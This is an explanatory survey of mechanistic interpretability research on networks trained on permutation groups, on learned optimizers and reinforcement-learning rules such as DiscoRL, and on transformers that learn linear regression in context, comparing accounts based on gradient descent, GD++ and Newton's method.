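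Across 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$, the group for six objects, over 99 per cent of neurons concentrated at least somewhat on cosets, usually very strongly. Removing the other neurons did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks. Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLUs with absolute values, which keep the magnitude of negative totals. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell, as their account predicts. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of multiplying 1s and −1s.

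The two accounts are hard to separate because they predict much the same scores. For the standard representation, the trace equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same position, minus one. A correct answer gets 4, and an answer with two objects swapped gets 2. Counting shared cosets of the kind in the example gives 5 and 3, each one higher. A researcher who finds that the traces fit the scores knows what the network computes, but not whether it computes it by multiplying matrices or by counting.

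### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that both groups had missed. The standard representation of $S_5$ acts on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced arrows, and the matrix for any permutation rearranges these arrows. With four objects, the space has three dimensions and the arrows point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron in the circuit corresponds to a pair of arrows, so a complete circuit for $S_5$ needs 25 pairs.

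This structure explains both earlier observations. The neuron's weights are combinations of entries from the representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The weights also take the same value for every permutation that sends a given arrow to the same place, and those permutations form a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that the weights for a single input have this structure exactly when they have both properties. The structure also explains why networks learned a second four-by-four representation less often than the standard one. The second representation's smallest set of arrows has ten members, so its circuit needs 100 pairs.

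Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, following a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. The simplest proof is to run the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations and count the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove a bound nearly as high with less computation, so a good explanation should give a short proof and a high bound.

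The proof uses an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because the arrow circuit treats all pairs of permutations alike, a single run of this network shows by how much the correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong answer on every pair. A program then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer wins by 10 points and the differences could reduce that margin by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The lower bound on accuracy is the share of inputs for which the margin is large enough. A wrong explanation can make this bound too low to be useful, but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

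Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on $S_5$, whose average accuracy was effectively 100 per cent. The coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every network. The arrow explanation gave a bound of nearly 100 per cent for about half of them and zero for most of the others. Computing the arrow bound took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to check every input.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found many that did not fit their explanation. In some, a quantity varied between neurons in the same circuit when it should have been constant. In others, some pairs of arrows were missing. For the 55 networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7 per cent. Yet all the networks they examined had the properties that the two earlier groups had reported, so a researcher who checked only for those would probably have thought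 that one explanation covered them all.

The coset explanation could still be true despite the bound of zero, because it leaves many of the weights unspecified and the proof has to allow for their worst possible values. Wu and colleagues also concede that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. But when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation could not fit, they got similar results, so passing those tests does little to confirm the explanation, even though failing them might have refuted it.

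Later work has mostly supported the combined account. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two descriptions and derives an essentially equivalent structure for a related family of networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single representation. The proof covers networks that square their inputs and see the whole multiplication table during training, so it doesn't explain how networks generalise to unseen pairs.

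In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used representations to calculate, before training, which patterns a network's lookup tables should end up containing. When they restricted the tables for $S_5$ to those patterns, the median network generalised after 150 steps instead of 64,050. A restriction based on cosets alone never worked, but one that also contained the full representation did. Their theory allowed two equally small solutions for $S_5$, and all 20 unrestricted networks favoured the same one. They don't know why, though the difference between 25 and 100 pairs of arrows seems like a plausible reason.

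### When are two explanations the same?

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, proposed a general definition under which two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They also devised a test for whether two networks share an explanation that doesn't require finding the explanation first. They change parts of one network that don't matter for the task, to make a variant that should still use the same algorithm. Then they check whether the original network's activations resemble the variant's more than the second network's. The score is near 0 if the variant's are consistently closer, and near 1 if neither network's are.

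The researchers tried the test on six hand-built methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sorted the list and two counted its entries. Networks that used the same method scored high. Comparisons within the sorting group averaged 0.43, while comparisons between sorting and counting averaged 0.01. The test clearly separated sorting from counting, but the intermediate scores within the sorting group don't settle whether different ways of sorting are the same algorithm.

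I doubt that any test could avoid this. Sun and Toneva define an explanation relative to a chosen level of detail, because they found that definitions without one gave absurd results. They also cite work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Their experiments did not include Clock and Pizza networks. Their method also requires researchers to already know which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task.

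A claim to have found "the" algorithm in a network is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a level of detail and the networks it covers. Clock and Pizza are the same when described in terms of approximate cosets, but they combine the network's inputs differently, and at that level of detail at most one of them can describe a given circuit. Wu and colleagues make the most precise claim of this kind, but it covers only about half of the networks they trained on one group.

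### Old mathematics or new?

Zhong and colleagues called Pizza "previously undescribed", and Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they were not aware of their algorithm, the representation method, in any earlier literature. Neither paper reports a systematic search outside machine learning. Both algorithms use established mathematics. Pizza uses school trigonometry and absolute values, and the representation method uses standard facts about traces. Wu and colleagues say that their name for the sets of arrows is the only new term in their mathematical background. Approximate cosets are sequences of equally spaced numbers. Number theorists have long used closely related sets, called Bohr sets, in place of exact cosets when the modulus is prime.

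These algorithms are probably best classed as new combinations, at least until someone finds an earlier version. People wouldn't want to use them, because a programmer can combine two permutations of five objects with five table lookups, while the arrow circuit needs at least 25 neurons and a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

The research produced some new theorems, such as the logarithmic bound on frequencies and the proof that neurons settle on single representations. But people proved these theorems about networks rather than finding them in the weights.

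## What did networks trained as optimizers turn out to do?

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's weights at each step of training, and a better one could save a lot of money. People have designed dozens of optimizers, but most need careful tuning for each new problem. A learned optimizer is a neural network that produces the weight updates for another model. If it beats the hand-designed rules, it may contain a technique worth copying.

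### The standard techniques

The basic rule, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, is called gradient descent:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha g_k$$

Here x is a weight, $g_k$ is its gradient at step k (how steeply the loss rises as x increases), and α is the learning rate. The learning rate is hard to choose. Suppose the loss is $50x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$, a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. If α is above 0.02, each step across the valley overshoots to a point higher up the other side, and the loss grows without bound. If α is 0.01, it takes about 230 steps to cover nine-tenths of the distance along the floor to the minimum.

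Momentum helps by giving each weight a velocity, which builds up from past gradients:

$$v_{k+1} = \beta v_k - \alpha g_k, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + v_{k+1}$$

With β = 0.9, steps along the valley floor can grow to about ten times their original size, because the gradients there all point the same way. Steps across the valley tend to cancel out.

Gradient clipping caps the size of the gradient so that one very steep spot can't move the weights far. Adaptive methods give each weight its own learning rate. RMSProp, for example, divides each gradient by its recent average size, and Adam combines this with momentum. Practitioners also use schedules, which often raise the learning rate briefly at the start of training and then lower it.

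### Training a network to optimize

Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced these formulas with a recurrent network in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016). A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its state, from one step to the next. At Google, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained similar optimizers and took them apart. Each has the form

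$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, g_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + w^{T} h_{k+1}$$

where h is the state, F is the recurrent network, and the weights w turn the state into an update. Momentum fits the same template, with a state of just one number. The optimizer keeps a separate state for each weight of the model it is training, and its only input is that weight's gradient.

The researchers trained each optimizer by running it on sample problems and adjusting its weights to lower the average loss over the whole run. For this training they used Adam, gradient clipping and a decaying learning rate, standard techniques that the trained optimizers later outperformed.

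The researchers trained optimizers for four tasks. The simplest was linear regression on random data. The next was minimizing the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-variable test problem with a curved valley. The third was training a network with 8,577 parameters to separate two crescents of points (the "two moons" dataset). The fourth was training a network with 82,250 parameters to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For comparison, they tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam on each task, trying 2,500 combinations of settings for each method.

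The learned optimizer had the lowest average loss on all four tasks. The comparison favoured it, because it had been trained to minimise that average on problems from the same distribution as the test problems. Averaging over the run also rewards early progress. On linear regression, momentum was still lowering the loss late in the run, but the learned optimizer had already built up its lead.

### Two tools for reading an optimizer

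Maheswaranathan and colleagues first examined the optimizer's update function. They froze the optimizer's state, varied the gradient, and plotted the resulting change in the weight. Gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is set by the learning rate. Clipping flattens the ends of the line, momentum shifts the whole line up or down, and RMSProp changes its slope. They could plot a learned optimizer the same way, however complicated its state, and the steepness in the middle of the curve is its effective learning rate.

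To understand how the state changes over time, they looked for fixed points, which are states that F leaves unchanged when the gradient is held at zero. Near a fixed point h*, F is approximately linear:

$$F(h,g) \approx h^{*} + J(h-h^{*}) + bg$$

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each number in the next state depends on each number in the current one. The vector b does the same for the gradient. Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, J only stretches or shrinks the state, by a factor called the eigenvalue. If $v_j$ is the distance from the fixed point along direction j, then

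$$v_j^{k+1} = \beta_j v_j^k + \alpha_j g^k$$

This is the momentum formula, apart from a sign. The eigenvalue $\beta_j$ determines how long past gradients affect the optimizer's updates. A gradient's effect falls to about 12 per cent after 20 steps if $\beta_j$ is 0.9, and after about 200 steps if it is 0.99.

The algebra alone makes almost any recurrent optimizer look like momentum near a fixed point, so the experiments had to show that the optimizers actually operate there and that only a few directions matter. On the first three tasks, the state always converged to a single fixed point, and one or two directions dominated. On MNIST, the state could settle anywhere along a line of fixed points, and several directions acted as momentum, retaining past gradients for different lengths of time. Lucas and colleagues had already proposed an optimizer of this kind, called aggregated momentum.

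The best evidence that a trained optimizer can rediscover momentum comes from a linear regression optimizer that performed only as well as momentum. One direction in its dynamics stood out, with an eigenvalue and learning rate that matched the best momentum settings for that task. Running the dynamics along that direction alone gave almost the same result as running the full optimizer. With more training, the optimizer began to outperform momentum.

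### What the better optimizers added

All the optimizers limited their response to large gradients, though gradients in the linear regression task were rarely large enough for this to matter. The limit applied more often on the Rosenbrock function, where the steepness varies a lot. Oddly, in the MNIST optimizer, a larger gradient produced a smaller update beyond a certain point. This happened in several training runs with different random starts, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't know what purpose it serves, if any. A useful comparison may be the rules statisticians have long used to give less weight to extreme observations.

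The optimizers for linear regression and MNIST learned to warm up and then decay the learning rate, though they weren't given the step number. Their state starts away from any fixed point and drifts towards one even if every gradient is zero. The drift is at right angles to w, so it doesn't move the model's weights, but it does change the effective learning rate.

The optimizers also lowered their learning rate after a series of large gradients. To see how, the researchers held the gradient at various nonzero values and found the fixed point for each. On the first three tasks, these points formed an S-shaped curve. Large positive gradients pull the state towards one end of the curve and large negative gradients towards the other. The update function is shallower at both ends, so the learning rate falls. When the gradients shrink, the state returns to the middle and the learning rate rises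 again. The lowest rates on the curve roughly matched the best fixed rate for momentum, which presumably has to be low enough to handle an occasional large gradient. A learned optimizer can use a higher rate the rest of the time. On MNIST, the line of fixed points seems to have a similar effect.

Finally, the MNIST optimizer used different learning rates for different parts of the model. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums, had much lower rates than the weights, and later layers had higher rates than earlier ones. The optimizer receives no information about layers, but biases tend to have larger gradients at the start, which could be how it distinguishes biases from weights. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this finding is "correlative, not causal", so the optimizer may be responding to something else that varies with layer and parameter type.

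The researchers describe momentum, clipping and schedules as known techniques and the learning rate adaptation as new. They say the S-shaped curve has an effect similar to that of RMSProp and AdaGrad, an earlier adaptive method, but that the network achieves it in a new way. RMSProp stores an average of squared gradients and divides by its square root, while the learned optimizer moves its state to a region where its response is weaker. This mechanism is new, at least provisionally, but it isn't obvious that a programmer would gain anything by using it.

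The researchers also did not turn their findings into an optimizer that people could use. They wrote that they still lacked "a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together, and suggested that someone might later distil a compact optimizer. They did not remove the mechanisms one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the advantage over Adam.

### Turning learned optimizers into formulas

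Some researchers made learned optimizers larger. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, trained one using about 4,000 TPU-months, or more than 300 years on one of Google's AI chips. They reported that VeLO trained networks faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 of their benchmark tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) re-tested VeLO and found that it was not consistently better or faster than standard optimizers, and that it was sensitive to a setting for the number of training steps. If a learned optimizer's advantage disappears on other tasks, researchers may have less to learn from reverse-engineering it.

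Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, took up the idea of distillation. They recorded the gradients that a learned optimizer received and the updates it produced, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas that fit data. One result, slightly rearranged, was

$$\Delta x_t = -0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\mathrm{asinh}(t)}\,\mathrm{erf}\Big(\sinh(g_t)+\sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i\tanh(g_{t-i})\Big)$$

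The parts of this formula are familiar. The exponential is a schedule that shrinks roughly as $t^{-0.835}$. The sum over the last 20 gradients is a form of momentum. The erf function is S-shaped and levels off, so it acts as soft clipping. A different method applied to a different optimizer had revealed most of the same techniques.

The exact formula deserves less trust. When Zheng and colleagues tested their method on Adam, whose formula they knew, the result explained 89 per cent of the variance but contained terms that are not in Adam. The formula they extracted from their best learned optimizer explained 88 per cent. They then retuned its coefficients on an image-recognition network with 23.5 million parameters, far larger than the original optimizer could handle. Trained with the retuned formula, the network reached 95.40 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.31 per cent for the best version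 of gradient descent with momentum in the same table. The formula is usable, but the margin is tiny and some of the performance comes from the retuning.

Finding new optimizers may not require training a network to act as one. Finkelstein and Brum (2026), in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, searched directly for formulas built from the components of standard optimizers. The formulas they found beat the best tuned standard optimizer in 25 of 30 small tests.

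In *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2022), Lange, Schaul and colleagues extracted a rule for problems where no gradient is available. An evolution strategy tries random variations of a solution and moves towards those that score well. Their network, with fewer than 500 weights, sets how much each variation counts. It learned to shift between copying the best variation and averaging over many. They removed its components in turn and arrived at an explicit rule that they call simple to implement and highly competitive, although every component they removed had helped early in a search.

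### A two-line rule for reinforcement learning

The clearest success is in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn rewards. The agent's policy gives each possible action a probability. After the agent tries an action, the learning algorithm estimates the action's advantage, A, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. It then raises the action's probability if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative. Large changes based on noisy estimates can ruin a policy. PPO, a widely used algorithm, therefore removes the incentive to change the probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, often 20 per cent, in the intended direction.

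In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) replaced PPO's limit on policy changes with a small network that learns when to restrict them. They initialized the network to behave much like PPO and trained it on a single task, controlling a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The network's inputs all derive from two quantities, A and r (the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one), so the researchers could plot everything it does on one heat map.

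The map differed from PPO's in two main ways, which they captured in a formula for the penalty that the algorithm subtracts from rA:

$$f(r,A)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{ReLU}\left((r-1)A-2\tanh\frac{(r-1)A}{2}\right) & A\ge 0\\[4pt] \mathrm{ReLU}\left(A\log r-0.6\tanh\frac{A\log r}{0.6}\right) & A<0\end{cases}$$

The slope of rA − f shows how hard the algorithm pushes the probability up or down. For an action with an advantage of 1, the push starts at 1 and falls to 0.79 when the probability has doubled. For an advantage of 4, it starts at 4 and falls to 0.28. The sharper drop makes sense because extreme advantages may be estimation errors. For an advantage of −1, the algorithm pushes the probability down to about 56 per cent of its old value, and pushes it back up if it falls further. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that have done badly so far.

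The formula performed as well as the network, and both beat PPO in most of the simulated environments, including ones the network was not trained on. The researchers left out some sharp spikes in the heat map because adding them did not improve performance.

People can use this rule without the network, and it captures the features that seem to matter. It probably combines existing ideas in a new way. Lu and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues for the idea of pushing a probability back, which they call rollback, and other algorithms already encourage agents to avoid committing to one action.

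It is also a borderline case of reverse-engineering, because the researchers learned from the network's behaviour by plotting its output and did not need to look at its neurons. They had kept the number of inputs small partly to make such plots possible. Starting from PPO also mattered, since a version trained from scratch did much worse.

### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, published a much more ambitious learned rule in *Nature*. It builds on *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, in which Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a learned rule could replace basic concepts of the field such as the value function, which predicts future reward.

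An agent trained with the new rule, DiscoRL, outputs a policy and lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, reads a short stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards and sets targets for both the policy and the numbers. The agent's weights are then updated to bring its outputs closer to those targets. At first the meta-network is random, so its targets are useless. The researchers ran many agents in different environments, estimated how small changes to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance, and adjusted it to improve that performance. Over time, the numbers with no assigned meaning became predictions that help the agent learn.

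Researchers trained one version of the learning rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on a broader set of 103 environments. A reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), reports that Disco57 outperformed all earlier published hand-designed rules on Atari and also did well on games that weren't used during discovery. Disco103 did better on nearly everything else and reached human level on Crafter, a survival game. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips.

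According to the same summary, Disco57's unlabelled predictions often spike before large rewards and contain information about how varied the agent's future actions will be. They also depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and value function do. Changing the later predictions strongly affects the current targets, so the rule uses them to train earlier ones. Training thus produced bootstrapping, one of the oldest ideas in reinforcement learning.

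Oh and colleagues say the predictions capture "novel semantics". That may well be true, but knowing that a prediction carries information about rewards and future actions is not enough to work out what it predicts, or to write a replacement for the meta-network.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examined a different part of the rule, the memory that Disco103 keeps from one update to the next. Luo tested what the memory does by resetting it to zero after every update. In Catch, a simple game, the intact rule worked with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size, but without its memory it failed when rewards were smaller than normal. Resetting the memory made no such difference in another game, Breakout. These experiments give causal evidence of what the memory does, which the original study of learned optimizers lacked for its layer-by-layer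 rates. They don't show how the memory does it, and engineers already have explicit methods for rescaling rewards.

Lehman (2025) argued in a *Nature* commentary that people had chosen the space of possible rules, which effectively ruled out any truly different conception of reinforcement learning. DiscoRL still had far more freedom than Lu and colleagues' network, which started from PPO and depended on two quantities. That freedom also makes DiscoRL much harder to interpret, because no single heat map can show everything its meta-network does.

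## What algorithm does a transformer run on examples in its prompt?

The learned optimizers were designed to turn gradients into updates. A language model isn't explicitly designed to learn from its prompt, yet it can pick up a task from a few examples there. Researchers call this in-context learning. Given three English words with their French translations and a fourth English word, the model will usually supply the fourth translation. Its weights stay fixed, so any learning takes place in its activations. Nobody programmed the method it uses, so people might learn something from it.

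Most of the reverse-engineering uses linear regression, a much simpler task than translation. The prompt contains pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$ and a query $x$. Each $x_i$ is a list of numbers, and $y_i$ is a weighted sum of them, $w\cdot x_i$, with weights $w$ that aren't in the prompt. Every prompt has a new $w$, so the network has to infer it from the pairs instead of memorising it. Garg and colleagues began testing transformers on this task in 2022. The textbook method, ordinary least squares, chooses the $w$ that minimises the sum of squared errors on the examples. Trained transformers predict about as well as least squares, but we can't tell from this how they do it.

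### One attention layer as one gradient step

The analysis is easiest with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into weights that sum to one. If each token $e_i$ holds a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, a linear attention layer computes

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_V e_i)\,\big[(W_K e_i)\cdot(W_Q e_j)\big]$$

The square bracket is the score for how well tokens i and j match, $W_V e_i$ is the information that the layer copies, and P is a final matrix. Now choose $W_K$ and $W_Q$ to keep only the x part of a token, $W_V$ to keep only the y part with its sign reversed, and P to multiply by a constant, η/N. The layer then leaves every x alone and changes every y:

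$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

The query's y starts at zero, so the layer changes it to $-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i(x_i\cdot x)$. One step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error, starting from $w=0$ with learning rate η, gives $w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, which predicts $w\cdot x$ for the query. The layer's output is the same prediction with the opposite sign, computed without forming $w$ explicitly.

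Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and η is 0.2. The hidden weight is 2, so the right answer is 6. Gradient descent moves $w$ from 0 to 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1 and predicts 3. Attention scores the examples at 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, multiplies the scores by the y values, adds them to get 30, and multiplies by 0.1, which also gives 3. The layer also subtracts the predictions of $w=1$ from the examples' y values, reducing them from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. A second identical layer therefore adds 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5 to the prediction, and each further layer halves the remaining error. With η = 0.4, one layer would have predicted 6, but the best rate depends on the examples, and training fixes η before the network receives them.

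### What training found

This construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023). A construction shows only that a layer could work this way, so the researchers also trained one linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples, each with ten input numbers, and compared it with the construction. After they corrected for an arbitrary scaling, the trained weights visibly matched the constructed ones. A network that used the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. The trained layer and gradient descent also performed worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. When the researchers applied the layer 50 times in a row, scaling down the updates to keep them stable, its loss fell as gradient descent's did.

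This is better evidence than most reverse-engineering provides, because it comes from the weights as well as the outputs. The result fits ordinary transformers less well. A single softmax head could not match a gradient step. With two heads, the trained weights made one head cancel most of the distortion in the other, so the layer came close to gradient descent but did not match it. Ordinary prompts also put x and y in separate tokens. On these prompts, a two-layer network performed only as well as one gradient step, apparently because it used its first layer to copy each y next to its x, much as the first head of an induction circuit stores the previous token.

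### GD++

Deeper networks did better than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the layers were changing the inputs as well as the targets, and they named the method GD++. Its two update lines are

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \gamma XX^{T}x_j$$

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \Delta w\cdot x_j$$

Here X is a matrix with the example inputs as its columns, $\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$ is the gradient step, and γ is another constant. The second line is the update from the one-layer network. In a network that applied the same layer twice, tuning η and γ was enough to reproduce the trained model's behaviour. A five-layer network with different weights in each layer needed a separate η and γ for each layer. In that network, the trained and constructed weights could no longer be averaged without raising the loss, so the evidence for the deeper networks is mostly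 behavioural.

The change to the inputs helps because of what least squares has to compute. Its exact solution contains the inverse of $XX^T$, which is the matrix equivalent of dividing by a number, and linear attention can only multiply and add. Division can be approximated with those operations. For any number a between 0 and 2,

$$\frac{1}{a} = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$$

If a is 0.8, the first two terms give 1.2, and the full series gives 1.25. The version for matrices, called the Neumann series, is

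$$(XX^T)^{-1} = 2\gamma\left[I + (I-2\gamma XX^T) + (I-2\gamma XX^T)^2 + \dots\right]$$

where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of 1. The first two terms add up to $4\gamma(I-\gamma XX^T)$. GD++ multiplies every input by $I-\gamma XX^T$, so apart from a constant, each layer applies a very rough inverse. The series converges only if the eigenvalues of $XX^T$ lie between 0 and 1/γ. In the trained networks that von Oswald and colleagues checked, they did.

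The change to the inputs makes the loss less like a narrow valley. An eigenvalue λ of $XX^T$ measures how steeply the loss curves in one direction, and the change turns it into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks the large eigenvalues most. The valley in the earlier gradient descent example, $50x^2+\tfrac12 y^2$, has curvatures of 100 and 1, so its condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest, is 100. With γ = 0.005, one layer changes the curvatures to 25 and 0.99. Two more layers, with γ raised each time to suit the new curvatures, bring the condition number down to 6.6 and then 1.9, and by then gradient descent is fast. Von Oswald and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, not a proof.

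A proof does exist for the one-layer case. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, showed that the best weights for a single linear attention layer carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which gives each direction its own learning rate. If the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with variance $\lambda_i$ in direction i, and the prompt holds n examples, the best rate is

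$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

With many examples, this rate is close to $1/\lambda_i$, which cancels out the valley. With few examples, the second term lowers the rate. For variances of 100 and 1, the two rates differ by a factor of nearly 100 if n is very large but only about 11 if n is 10.

For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues proved only that some critical points, where the loss is level, correspond to known methods. One of these methods is GD++, when the inputs vary equally in all directions. They could not prove that these points have the lowest possible loss, though the loss there was close to zero in their three-layer experiments.

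### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Most of this evidence comes from networks with linear attention. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues studied a full 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2 design, trained on prompts with up to 40 examples of 20 numbers each. They concluded that it works much more like iterative Newton, a method for finding matrix inverses that Günther Schulz published in 1933, than like gradient descent.

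For a single number a, iterative Newton improves a guess m at 1/a with the rule $m \leftarrow 2m - am^2$. If a is 4 and the first guess is 0.1, the next guesses are 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499. The relative error starts at 0.6 and is squared each time. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would only multiply its error by 0.6 at each step, so it would need 31 steps to reach the accuracy that Newton reaches in five. This is second-order convergence: near the solution, the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. For regression, the rule becomes

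$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

where $S = XX^T$ and $M_k$ is the current estimate of its inverse.

Fu and colleagues compared algorithms in two ways. First, they listed each algorithm's prediction errors as the number of examples in the prompt grows, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional. Second, they found the weight vector $w$ that best fits each algorithm's predictions on many queries, and compared those vectors. To see what the transformer had computed by each layer, they trained a separate output layer to make predictions from that layer's activations. They then looked for the number of Newton iterations, or gradient steps, that best matched each layer.

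The transformer's similarity score was 0.991 with Newton's method and 0.957 with gradient descent. That difference is weak evidence by itself, because any two methods that are close to the right answer will give similar results. The rate of progress is stronger evidence. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton iterations, while the number of gradient steps needed to keep up grew exponentially, with some layers making as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

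Fu and colleagues also trained the transformer on inputs with a condition number of 100 and chose the steep directions at random for every prompt. This rules out a fixed preconditioner like the one in Ahn and colleagues' theorem, because no single set of learning rates suits every prompt. The transformer matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier data. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to match it.

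The progress of BFGS, another method that uses information about curvature, also matched the transformer's progress from layer to layer. The researchers therefore "do not claim that Transformers specifically implement Iterative Newton", only that they implement some approximately second-order method. They proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but that construction does one iteration per layer and the trained network seemed to do three, so the network isn't simply following their construction. They compared predictions and did not trace the method in the weights, so their description fits a more realistic network than von Oswald and colleagues' does, but is much less specific.

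The two accounts are also closer than they look. The evidence against plain gradient descent is strong, but von Oswald and colleagues had already found that deep networks outperform it. GD++ is harder to rule out because each layer works on inputs that earlier layers have transformed, and the corrections compound. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found a variant of gradient descent that reaches second-order rates by approximating the inverse implicitly. Calling such a method "first-order" or "second-order" is partly a matter of taste.

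Even linear-attention networks may not all use gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that training a linear-attention transformer on simple regression mainly taught it to calculate the answer with an exact formula, rather than take gradient steps towards it.

### Do language models learn this way?

All these networks were trained only on regression problems, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text and learn in context as a by-product. In 2023, Dai and colleagues claimed that language models nevertheless do something similar, and that examples in a prompt act like fine-tuning, in which gradient descent adjusts the model's own weights.

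Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the small-model results don't show that pretrained language models learn in context by gradient descent. Those results show that some set of weights can carry out gradient descent, or that training on regression will find such weights, but not that training on text will. The constructed weights are also far sparser than real ones. At the size of LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, the construction would need more than 99.99 per cent of the key and query weights to be zero, and far fewer are.

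They then gave LLaMa-7B up to eight examples of a classification task, either in the prompt or as data for fine-tuning, and compared the ten most likely next tokens. The predictions from the two methods differed more than the predictions from in-context learning did when the order of the examples changed. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42 per cent accuracy at classifying news stories, and needed 512 examples to reach 69 per cent.

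The order of the examples is a separate problem for the theory. It strongly affects a language model's output, but it has no effect on gradient descent, which averages over all the examples. A version of gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time would be sensitive to order, but Shen and colleagues tested two such versions and found that in-context learning was still significantly more sensitive.

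*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined Dai and colleagues' measurements, one of which compared how a prompt and fine-tuning each change the output of the attention layers. It showed that Dai and colleagues' normalisation of this measure could give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. Without the normalisation, untrained models, which can't learn in context, scored slightly higher than trained ones. On a corrected comparison of attention patterns, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one on only three of five datasets.

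They also pointed out that fine-tuning adjusts each layer using information from later layers, whereas a model reading a prompt passes information only from earlier layers to later ones. When they changed gradient descent to meet the same restriction, its average similarity to in-context learning rose but remained low, going from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second.

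Neither critique refutes the results on small networks. Deutch and colleagues stress that the regression studies make a different claim, which is that a transformer fits a small linear model held in its activations. The problem with the order of the layers doesn't affect this claim. Shen and colleagues concede that the claim they attacked, which covers every pretrained transformer and every task, may be too strong to be a fair target. They also couldn't search every subset of LLaMa's weights for a hidden model that gradient descent might be updating. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

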